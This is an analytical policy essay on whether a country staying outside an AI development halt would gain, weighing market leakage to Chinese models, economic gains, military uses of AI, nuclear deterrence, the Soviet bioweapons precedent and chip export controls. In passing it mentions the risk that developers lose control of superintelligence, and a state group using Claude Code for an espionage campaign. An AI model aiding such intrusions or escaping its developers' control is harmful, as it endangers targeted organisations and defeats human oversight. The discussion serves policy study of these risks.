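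American companies began moving to Chinese models in large numbers even without a halt. The best public figures come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to the model they choose and counts the tokens, the word fragments used to measure AI use. Chinese models averaged 11% of its traffic in 2025 and exceeded 30% every week from early February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, which analyzes a year of OpenRouter data, shows that they overtook American models around 19 March, stayed ahead, and reached nearly two-thirds of use in July. Free Chinese models made up only about 10% of the traffic, so free access doesn't explain the change.

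Many users of Chinese AI models are American. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that in August 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that most of these were Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. The article covers an investigation by two US House committees, which gathered documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash, and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. All three companies said they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and that Chinese models compete on all four. Anysphere had built its own coding model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

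But OpenRouter's data leave out everything that customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, as well as Chinese models that companies run on their own machines. Airbnb said its AI ran overwhelmingly on American models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

DoorDash sends harder code-review tasks to an American frontier model and simpler ones to a Chinese model, according to OrissaPOST's *Congressional committees probe DoorDash's use of Chinese AI model*. Chinese companies are already winning the simpler work on price. American companies keep the difficult work because their models are better, an advantage that a halt would erode. American companies would start to lose sales before a Chinese model overtook theirs, since customers have less reason to pay many times the price as the difference in quality shrinks. Customers can also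 switch quickly because nothing physical has to move. The Decoder reports that Lindy, an American startup, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and says it is saving millions.

Distrust limits this. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. This is weak evidence about other customers, because Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, develops its own models. American companies could also cut their prices during a halt, because they would no longer be paying to train the next model.

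Only the extra movement that a halt causes counts as leakage. Chinese models gained their share of OpenRouter while American companies were developing new models as fast as they could, so much of the movement that critics might blame on a halt would have happened anyway.

### Would American losses become Chinese revenue?

ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown would hurt American labs but that the revenue they lost "wouldn't necessarily flow to the Chinese labs". Current earnings support this. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, even though Chinese models are widely used.

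Prices explain much of the difference. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that six of the nine most-used models on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November 2026 were Chinese. Those six processed 111 trillion tokens, while the three American models processed 19 trillion. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* gives list prices of $0.14 per million input tokens for a cheap DeepSeek model and $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At those prices, the Chinese traffic would bring in roughly $16 million a week and the American traffic roughly $96 million. Real bills differ because prices vary between models and output costs more than input, but American companies could still earn several times as much from about a sixth of the volume.

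Open weights further reduce Chinese developers' revenue. A company can download a model and run it without paying the developer, or rent it from a cloud provider that had no part in developing it. Airbnb says it uses its few Chinese models only through approved providers based in the United States. When a customer like Airbnb switches from an American model to a Chinese one, some of the money may go from one American company to another.

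The best argument against ChinaTalk is that simply having customers is valuable. Lu and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Other AI Race*, expect cheaper, "good enough" Chinese models to become the default in much of the developing world. They think Chinese infrastructure would be hard to replace once in place and would send data and revenue back to Chinese companies, which could then improve their technology. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes how this might happen if American investment collapsed. Western companies would retreat to premium customers and government contracts, leaving developing economies and other neglected markets to Chinese companies.

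Chinese companies earn so little today that even modest leakage would raise their revenue substantially. If a halt cost OpenAI and Anthropic new sales equal to 20% of their present revenue, and a quarter of that went to the six Chinese companies, leakage would be only 25%, but Chinese revenue would rise by half. Chinese companies might also be able to raise their prices. Low prices suit a company whose models are second best, but a Chinese company with the best model in the world could stop giving its weights away and charge what American companies charge now. Outlook India reports that Beijing is already considering limits on foreign access to China's leading models.

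On the other hand, if good-enough models win these markets, having the most advanced model matters less there than price, financing and local service. American companies could compete on all three during a halt, since their models would also be good enough. Chinese companies are short of chips, which they would need both to train models and to serve paying customers. ChinaTalk's argument is probably right for the first year or so of a unilateral halt, when Chinese companies would still be selling cheaper, slightly worse models, but it is much weaker for a halt that lasts long enough for them to sell better ones.

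### Costs, people and capital

MIRI warns that companies outside a halt would not have to pay to comply with it, so they could undercut companies inside, which would then lobby their governments not to join. Companies outside would have this advantage from the first day. It would hardly matter between the United States and China, because prices there already differ by far more than compliance is likely to cost. The advantage could be important between similar competitors, such as two software companies in Canada and the United States. For example, the 16-chip rule in MIRI's draft treaty might require the company inside the halt to move its chips, while its competitor could leave its own in place.

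Researchers could move to a country outside the halt within months. MIRI points out that few people can advance the frontier, so an outsider could gain a great deal from hiring even a handful. If only the United States halted, China would be a natural destination for some. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees there, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number are staying there to work. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* warns that the Trump administration risks driving Chinese researchers out of the US even without a halt. If both the US and China halted, the obvious destinations would be London, Paris or Toronto, where an American researcher might be happier to live than in China.

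Outside countries would gain less from researchers moving there if they lacked the chips those researchers need to test their ideas. Someone who left an American laboratory for a Chinese one would join an industry with about a sixteenth of America's computing power, and someone who went to Paris would probably have even less. Members could also pay their researchers to stay and work on safety, and might pass laws restricting the work those researchers do abroad.

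Capital can move to countries outside the halt faster than people can. In testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) compared the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 with the $53 billion that Alibaba planned to invest in AI over three years. If 3% of the American spending went to Alibaba instead, the company's annual AI investment would more than double. But the money wouldn't help much if export controls kept Alibaba from buying the best chips. Chan names both these controls and a lack of capital as constraints on Chinese laboratories.

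Data centres are the slowest to move, because each new one needs a site, a building and a large supply of electricity. Existing ones would stay busy during a halt, since people would still be using today's models. Companies already have some reason to build abroad, because local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 American projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Brussels Times. A moratorium on construction, like the one in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, would give them a stronger reason. The bill's ban on hardware exports is meant to prevent this, because a data centre in Canada or the Gulf would need American chips.

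### What carbon pricing suggests

Carbon pricing already binds companies in some countries and not others. When a government charges for carbon emissions, production may move to places where emitting is free. Carbon leakage is the resulting rise in foreign emissions, measured as a share of the cut at home.

Measured carbon leakage has mostly been smaller than models predicted. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies. Simulations put leakage at 27% on average, with a range from −8% to 90%. (A negative rate means that foreign emissions also fell, for instance because cleaner technology spread.) Studies of leakage through trade after the schemes had started gave a combined estimate close to zero. Other work has found moderate leakage. *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (Teusch,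 D'Arcangelo and colleagues, 2024) used satellite data on cement and steel plants in 140 countries and found that leakage cancels 13% of domestic cuts. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, an OECD working paper covering 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020, found a median rate of about 3% and an average of 14%, with much higher rates in small open economies.

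These figures are low partly because carbon prices were low for years and governments gave exposed industries free permits. Investment moved more readily than trade. Chen and colleagues found clear evidence that companies shifted investment away from regulated places, even under Chinese pilot schemes with an average price of about $5 a tonne. Some of the European studies they reviewed found larger shifts in industries with less fixed capital. An AI laboratory that rents its chips may be more like those industries than like a steelworks.

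AI services are also easier to trade across borders than cement. Electricity may be a better comparison, and its predicted leakage is high. Chen and colleagues cite one simulation in which leakage from California's scheme is 45%, because the state can import power from its neighbours.

A halt also differs from a carbon price in how soon leakage begins. A carbon price makes members' existing cement more expensive immediately, while a halt stops members from selling better AI that, at first, nobody else can sell either. Leakage of new sales would therefore start low and rise as outsiders passed the level at which members had stopped. How far it rose would depend on outsiders' access to chips. A foreign cement company can build another kiln to meet new demand, but an AI company without access to chips can't expand in the same way unless it publishes its weights and lets customers supply the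 hardware.

In the carbon studies, wider membership greatly reduces leakage. Predicted leakage falls by nearly five percentage points for every additional 10 percentage points of world emissions that a scheme covers. In one simulation, leakage through lost competitiveness drops from 28% to 3% when China joins the European Union's effort. A halt by the US and China might limit leakage in AI in a similar way. Mistral, the French developer, had 0.6% of OpenRouter's traffic over a year, so customers looking for a frontier model from a third country would at first have almost no alternatives.

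A low leakage rate would not make a halt safe. MIRI fears that a single reckless project could cause the catastrophe the halt was meant to prevent, and such a project could exist even if outsiders took only 1% of the members' lost sales. Carbon cuts are different, because if 10% of a cut leaks abroad, the other 90% still helps.

### What better AI at home would be worth

A country outside the halt could gain more from using better AI than from selling it. How much more depends on how much AI adds to economic growth, and economists' estimates of that differ by a factor of about ten. In 2023, Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years. In 2024, MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over a similar period. Both forecasts were based on what AI could do at the time, so the lower one in particular may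 be out of date.

These figures can still give a sense of scale. Suppose companies take ten years to adopt AI fully, at an even pace, and an outsider's newer models are worth twice as much as the frozen ones. On the Goldman Sachs figure, the frozen models would add about 0.7% to output each year and the newer ones 1.4%. After three years with the newer models, the outsider would be about 2% richer than with the frozen ones. On Acemoglu's figure, it would be about 0.2% richer. If only the United States halted, China would have to wait most of a year before those three years began.

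Members would forgo the extra 0.2% to 2% at home, by the same rough calculation. They would also lose foreign sales and some of the value of investments made in the expectation of better models. But they would save the cost of training new models and could use the freed chips to serve customers. Shareholders would lose first, because share prices would fall as soon as investors expected a halt.

The gain is small in these examples because adoption is slow. A company has to find uses for a model, connect it to its own systems, check its work and reorganise jobs around it. Members could continue doing all of this during a halt. China's government already puts adoption first, and Chan describes national programmes to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, research and public services. A country that did this well with older models could gain more than a country that had better models but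 knew less about how to use them. However, newer models might be easier to adopt if they needed less supervision. The estimates would also be far too low for AI that could do most jobs or carry out its own research. The possibility of such AI is the strongest economic reason to stay outside a halt, but it is also the kind of AI that advocates of a halt think developers could lose control of.

Italy provided a small test of what a country loses when its neighbours have better AI. Its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks from 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries, and found that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. People still quote the 50% figure,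 but Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced the paper.

The new version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), compared the output of over 36,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in the four working days before and after Italy's ban on ChatGPT. The programmers were in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. The ban had no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, though their routine work fell slightly. For less experienced programmers, the chance of producing any output on a given day rose by about 10% over the first two business days of the ban.

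Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for much longer, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced output, measured by new projects and code contributions, by 6.4%, and reduced the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Novices' output depended most on ChatGPT, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to judge software work, which goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. Their estimate is therefore the more useful of the two, though the number of contributions is a poor measure of what the contributions are worth.

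Financial markets reacted more strongly. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that the shares of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than those of less exposed companies. A month's profit is usually less than 1% of a company's value, so a month of lost work can't explain a gap that large. Investors may have feared a longer ban, or something else may have affected the same companies.

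The Italian evidence applies only indirectly to a halt. Italians lost a tool they were already using, whereas members of a halt would keep theirs. But Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, or reach ChatGPT through a VPN that hid their location. The 2023 version of ChatGPT was also much weaker than today's models. The studies suggest that a country can go without the best AI for a month and lose only a little output, but they can't show what happens when the gap lasts for years and keeps widening.

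### What outsiders would lose

A Chinese company that surpassed the best models built before the halt would have no American leader to copy and would have to pay for its own failed experiments. Its research costs would therefore rise just as it was trying to profit from its lead.

Investment might also fall everywhere instead of moving abroad. Investors in AI companies are paying for models that don't exist yet, and a halt in the United States would make them less sure how soon governments elsewhere would allow such models. The industry's finances were already under some strain in 2026. The Brussels Times reports that the largest cloud companies had issued more than $350 billion in bonds that year, and that lenders wanted a higher premium on AI-related debt than on other investment-grade bonds. Chatham House gives a reason to think China would suffer less than the United States from a collapse: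 its AI industry draws on state investment and subsidies as well as private capital, and concentrates on cheaper models and practical uses.

Countries outside the halt that supply the AI industry could lose sales in the first year. If the United States stopped alone, these could include Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which earn a great deal from the chips and memory in American data centres and the machines used to make them. Companies would still need chips to run existing models, but not to train better ones.

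Most countries have no frontier laboratory and import their AI. If only the United States halted, they would stop receiving better American models and might later buy Chinese ones. If the United States and China both halted, they would have to wait for better models until a third country reached the frontier. They would be as badly off as users in the member states, but would have had no say in the decision. Few of them could develop better models themselves. Lu and Winter-Levy note that Africa and Latin America have almost no centres of AI computing.

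These importers could still do a lot with existing models. Alibaba's Qwen3 models reportedly handle 119 languages and dialects, including Bengali, Burmese and Urdu, and users can keep running and adapting the copies they have downloaded. Lu and Winter-Levy argue that in many poorer countries the outcome will depend less on who has the most powerful model than on who provides reliable infrastructure, suitable applications and finance. A halt would leave all three available. Such a country would lose more over time, as it ran out of new uses for the older models and began to need things that only a newer one could do.

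## What military advantage could a country outside the halt gain?

Members' armed forces would keep all the models and weapons they had before a halt. An outsider's military advantage would come from having a newer model, which would take most of a year to arrive after an American halt. The size of the advantage would depend on how much the newer model improved performance on each military task and how quickly the outsider's forces could put it to use.

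### From a better model to military power

A better model would bring results soonest in cyber operations, because software attacks don't require manufacturing. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser. Human experts and specialised scanning tools had missed the oldest flaw, which had been in one operating system for 27 years, as Dodge and Hochberg recount in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). Mythos can also combine several flaws into one attack without human help.

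Defenders can use the same ability. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, says that the company gave the model to selected organisations first, and that the makers of Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Members could continue this work during a halt, and attackers could no longer use the flaws they had fixed. But members might miss flaws that only a newer model could find, and many organisations are slow to install fixes.

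Existing models already help attackers a lot. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group had Anthropic's Claude Code do 80% to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, and broke into roughly four of them. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that an Iran-linked group later used Claude to try to target American naval forces. A newer model from a country outside the halt would add to a threat that members already face.

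The best evidence on intelligence analysis and planning comes from the American war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. Maven began in 2017 as a specialised tool for searching drone footage. It now also draws on satellite images and reports of troop movements, and people can question it in ordinary language through a general language model, at first Claude, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). One person familiar with the system told the Washington Post that adding Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into near-real-time decisions, as reported in News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). By September more than 100,000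 personnel were using it, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

With this help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) describes a war with no conclusive victory after nine months. By July the American commander had reportedly told the White House that his forces had mostly run out of listed targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. Speed also made mistakes harder to catch. On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, and press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

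In Iran, the general model mainly added speed and made the system usable by far more people. Member countries would keep both benefits during a halt. A newer model might have drawn up the target list faster, but US forces ran short of targets before Iran gave in. A newer model would add more if it could judge which strikes serve a war's aims, but Feldstein says present systems do not attempt this.

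Updating the model inside a system like Maven can be quick. In a January 2026 strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that forces get the latest models within 30 days of public release. Anthropic expects China to field new AI abilities in "weeks, not years". But Maven took years to build, and a country outside the halt that lacks such a system would have to build one before a better model could help much.

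Autonomous weapons take longer, because someone has to manufacture them. The Chinese military is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, according to Anthropic. A general model can divide up a mission and help engineers write control software. The vehicles usually need smaller, specialised models, because they can't carry the hardware to run a large one or rely on a radio link to it. Members would still have these smaller models and could keep building drones.

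American procurement shows how slow hardware can be. Congress's audit office, GAO, found in 2026 that the costliest US weapons programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver something usable. Programmes on a faster track are supposed to take no more than five, but 18 of the 40 that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026). Small drones are quicker to make than warships, and China may well build faster than the United States, but neither country can field a new weapon as quickly as it can update software.

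Faster weapons research might eventually matter most. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. Pimpale argues that aerospace work is mostly intellectual labour, citing the accounts of two rocket companies. Research takes 28% to 48% of their spending, administration and sales about 21%, and production and launches the remaining 31% to 51%.

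Those figures don't easily yield a tenfold saving. If AI made research, administration and sales free, total costs would fall by only about half to two-thirds. For a tenfold saving, AI would also have to eliminate roughly 70% to 80% of production costs, which include materials and manual work. Pimpale points out that some components are expensive mainly because of the engineering and testing behind them, so part of that saving is possible. But without large advances in robotics, a cut by a factor of two or three seems more likely.

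### A modest edge or the power to coerce?

People often merge three claims about the military advantage a country outside the halt would gain: that it would be modest and temporary, that it would be large enough to coerce other countries, and that it would be so decisive that even nuclear weapons could not offset it.

A country outside the halt could probably gain a modest military edge, especially in cyber operations, but it could be brief. Amodei thinks Chinese and open-source developers could reproduce Mythos's abilities within six to 12 months, according to China Books Review's *Before parity*, and members that ended a halt could presumably catch up with an outsider too. Members could also use the halt to get more out of the models they have. Anthropic, which supports keeping a large American lead, concedes that a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by adopting them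 faster. If members never resumed development, though, the outsider's edge would keep growing.

A country outside the halt would need more than a slight military advantage to coerce another government, because that government would have to give up something it wants to keep. The outsider would have its best chance of doing this in a limited conflict, for example over Taiwan. Neither China nor the United States would want to start a nuclear war over the island, so better cyber operations, planning and drones could decide the fighting. A country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would be even more vulnerable to coercion.

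Superior technology has given countries little influence over nuclear powers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani argue that disputes between nuclear states depend more on resolve than on strength. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't force Russia to give way on what its leaders care about most. The United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea but have had little more success. Winter-Levy adds that sanctions, cyber operations and information campaigns have a very mixed record against nuclear-armed opponents.

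A lead of a few months in AI would probably not be enough for one country to coerce another. The United States has better technology than Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, but has not made it yield. It also failed to make North Vietnam and the Taliban yield, and neither had nuclear weapons. A country with much better AI than any army has today might still be able to coerce others.

### Could a lead defeat nuclear deterrence?

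*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that ability indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects the best-known claims that AI could provide such an advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that if AI improved very rapidly, a lead of only months could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with a monopoly on superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

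Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to retaliate after an attack. To remove that ability, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the enemy's weapons at once, disable the systems that command them, or shoot down whatever survived. Pimpale argues that all three are possible but expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defender has to spend far more than the attacker. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile's stayed the same, the country with better AI could afford more interceptors than its enemy could afford missiles. It could also pay for enough satellites and underwater drones to find hidden launchers and submarines.

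Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence would probably survive. A country can protect mobile launchers with netting and decoys, neither of which requires advanced AI. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attack that missed a single submarine could fail. The attacker also could not rehearse, so a president told by an AI system that it had located every enemy weapon would have to risk the country on an untested claim. They also point out that the United States was the first country to have nuclear weapons and did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union.

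Experts disagree about how much an imperfect first strike would protect the attacker. Most academics hold that if even a tenth of a large arsenal survived, the attacker would suffer a disaster. The US government has long held that limiting the damage matters, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, an AI advantage could make threats more credible even if it didn't guarantee a successful first strike.

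The more serious difficulty is that AI could advance too quickly for nuclear powers to adapt. They have had time to adapt so far because weapons improved step by step. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers what would have happened if the United States had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. Both sides would have been strongly tempted to strike first. Rapid AI progress could create a similar gap in capabilities, and the systems that protect a country's deterrent change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first American Columbia-class submarine, which shipbuilders began in 2020 and expect to finish in 2031.

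Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff could create dangerous periods. Members of a halt could anticipate some of these, because they would notice thousands of new interceptors or satellites. They could then respond with countermeasures or by ending the halt. They might not notice an outsider using AI to analyse intelligence it already had. But for China, the hardest targets would be American submarines, which have direct access to the open ocean and are extremely difficult to find.

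Fear of a decisive advantage could be dangerous even if no country achieved one. Members that thought their deterrent was at risk might put more weapons on high alert, or consider sabotaging or attacking the outsider's AI programme. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that military AI could leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and that weaker states losing ground might let AI make launch decisions.

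### What would make a lead decisive?

The military advantage an outsider could gain depends largely on whether it needs only a temporary lead or has to reach the top of the capability scale first. In Gan's three-year example, the leader halts and its rival passes it after a year, but the leader still reaches the top first after restarting. Gan uses the case to show that overtaking a halted leader is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because the rival can use its AI before either country reaches the top.

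Solving Gan's equations for this example shows how large the temporary lead becomes. The capability scale runs from 0% at the start of a takeoff to 100% at the end.

| Months after the halt begins | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | 0% | 6% |
| 36 (leader restarts) | 0% | 21% |
| 38 | 29% | 26% |
| 39.6 | 100% | 35% |

The rival is ahead for about 26 months. At its largest, the lead equals what the leader would have achieved in the first ten months of a full-speed takeoff. Those 26 months are plenty of time for cyber operations and for updating planning systems, but less than half of the five years that even a fast-track American weapons programme is supposed to take. For the rival to gain a decisive advantage, therefore, AI only a fifth of the way up the scale would have to speed up military production enormously, or a cyber attack would have to do lasting damage by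 itself.

A country that led in AI but stopped adding chips and never restarted could lose its lead permanently. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI may not give a decisive advantage over competitors whose AI is only slightly behind. That is reassuring about a short halt, but the argument would not apply to members that halted for a decade, because they would be more than slightly behind.

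The definition of a decisive lead also affects whether two equal countries could trust each other to stop. In Gan's game, if a secret lead worth six months of full-speed progress were decisive, no agreement between them could hold, because neither could monitor the other closely enough on terms both would accept. If a decisive lead required 12 months of progress, an agreement could last about a year, and if it required 18 months, nearly two years.

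### Would there be a prize to win?

Many supporters of a halt argue that a country outside it would gain nothing. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, they say, the first country to build it will lose control of it. Its own people would be among the victims, so it would have as much reason to stop as any other country.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why this might not be enough to stop a race. It starts with a nuclear first strike, which makes sense for a country only if the value of winning exceeds

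V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of attacking. With I = 1, D = 100 and a 90% chance of success, victory would have to be worth about 12. With a 50% chance, it would have to be worth 102. Fear of retaliation therefore restrains both countries. In an AI race, the argument goes, waiting brings no such safety. A country that waits can still die in a catastrophe caused by its rival, and if the rival succeeds, it ends up dominated.

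This reasoning assumes that the rival continues. If all countries but one have agreed to halt and have stopped, most of the remaining danger comes from the outsider. It would remove that danger by stopping too, so the size of the catastrophe would again be a reason for restraint.

The more an outsider hopes to gain by advancing alone, the greater the danger must be for it to prefer stopping. Gan's game values a country's survival at 1 and complete strategic control at 4. If both countries stop, they share control equally and face a 10% risk of catastrophe, which is worth 2.5 to each after costs. A country that advances alone and goes unpunished takes all the control but faces a 20% risk, which is worth 3.2 after costs. Raising that risk to 34% removes the advantage of advancing alone, and at 75% advancing alone is worth only 0.45. Gan chose these values for illustration, but they show that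 an outsider could prefer stopping even if it doesn't think disaster is certain.

A country outside the halt would have to believe in the danger to hold back, and many officials are more afraid of being late. Hegseth's memo tells the US military to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals don't fully match those of its users. A government outside a halt could easily think the same. Some models may also be good enough to give a military edge but too weak to escape control. An outsider could benefit from these without disaster if it knew when to stop building stronger ones. The argument that an outsider has nothing to gain is therefore much stronger for superintelligence than for the next few models.

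### When the United States gave up biological weapons

The United States has given up a whole class of weapons on its own before, and the Soviet Union took the opportunity to build more. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without requiring anything from other countries in return. He ordered the military to destroy its stocks and limited further research to defence, and in February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins.

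Nixon's advisers considered biological weapons slow and unpredictable. The weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal that could already deter a germ attack, and poorer countries might learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned them but included no inspections. It came into force in 1975.

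The Soviet Union responded by expanding its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected a violation but did not learn the programme's scale until the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

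The Soviet Union thus gained weapons that the United States could not match and had poor defences against. They might have killed enormous numbers of people in a major war, though the programme's known victims were Soviet citizens. There is no evidence that the weapons won the Soviet Union any political concessions. Soviet leaders could hardly threaten anyone with weapons they denied having, and American nuclear weapons still deterred their use.

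Dodge and Hochberg cite the Soviet record of breaking arms-control treaties as a reason to reject any agreement on AI. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports their view that a determined state will cheat when nobody can inspect it, but not the further claim that a country showing restraint must lose by it.

The comparison with biological weapons is weakest on the value of what the United States gave up. Its military had little use for those weapons, while much of the American government thinks AI will determine which country is strongest. A lead in AI could also help a country outside the halt speed up research on many other weapons, whereas a Soviet lead in germ warfare did not help Soviet engineers build better computers or missiles. And the United States could risk being wrong about Soviet compliance because its nuclear deterrent was secure. Some people expect advanced AI to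 make that deterrent less secure.

A large AI programme would also be harder to hide than the Soviet biological weapons programme, because Soviet laboratories could pass for ordinary medical ones, while the chips for large-scale AI training are hard to conceal. But a country that had never joined the halt would not need to hide its programme. It could openly use its lead to threaten others, which the Soviet Union could not do with its biological weapons, though members of the halt would also have more warning and could prepare.

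## How far could members keep chips and know-how from outsiders?

A country outside the halt could build AI openly, but it would still need chips, and the best chips all depend on a few companies in the United States and friendly countries. Members could refuse to sell chips to outsiders, and could try to keep their researchers' methods and their models' outputs to themselves. These measures would probably keep most outside countries below the frontier for years. They would slow China but not stop it, because China makes its own chips and already has many foreign ones.

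### Who controls each step of chipmaking?

Companies such as Nvidia design a chip's circuits, and a factory prints them onto silicon wafers with light, which is called lithography. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A factory with only the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines has to expose each layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. The finished processor goes into a package beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep it busy.

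Most of these steps have one to three important suppliers, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) show in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements.

| Step | Main suppliers | What China has |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon (United States) | Huawei, whose best chip has about a quarter of the power of Nvidia's best |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | None |
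| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, using DUV machines |
| Packaging | TSMC | Nothing at comparable scale |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Very little |

Refusing to sell chips has an immediate effect, but refusing to sell chipmaking machines takes longer to matter because factories keep the ones they have. Export restrictions have kept extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China since 2019, but Dutch sales of other advanced lithography equipment to China doubled in 2023 and doubled again in 2024, according to Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*. ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron still service machines in Chinese factories, and ending that service would probably hurt Chinese output sooner than ending new sales. The MATCH Act, a bill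 that reached Congress in April 2026, would ban sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to all of China and press allies to do the same.

Memory may be an even tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes how the US government extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. At the same time, the government claimed authority over more goods made outside the United States.

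No government controls the whole chip supply chain. If the United States halted alone and its allies disagreed with the decision, it could withhold Nvidia's chips, but it would have to persuade or threaten those allies to restrict the rest of the chain.

### If China stays outside

Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese report that relays the Wall Street Journal. But the chips are weak. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an IFP estimate that Huawei's output for the year will equal 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 (a much faster successor to the H100), compared with an American figure of 6.89 million.

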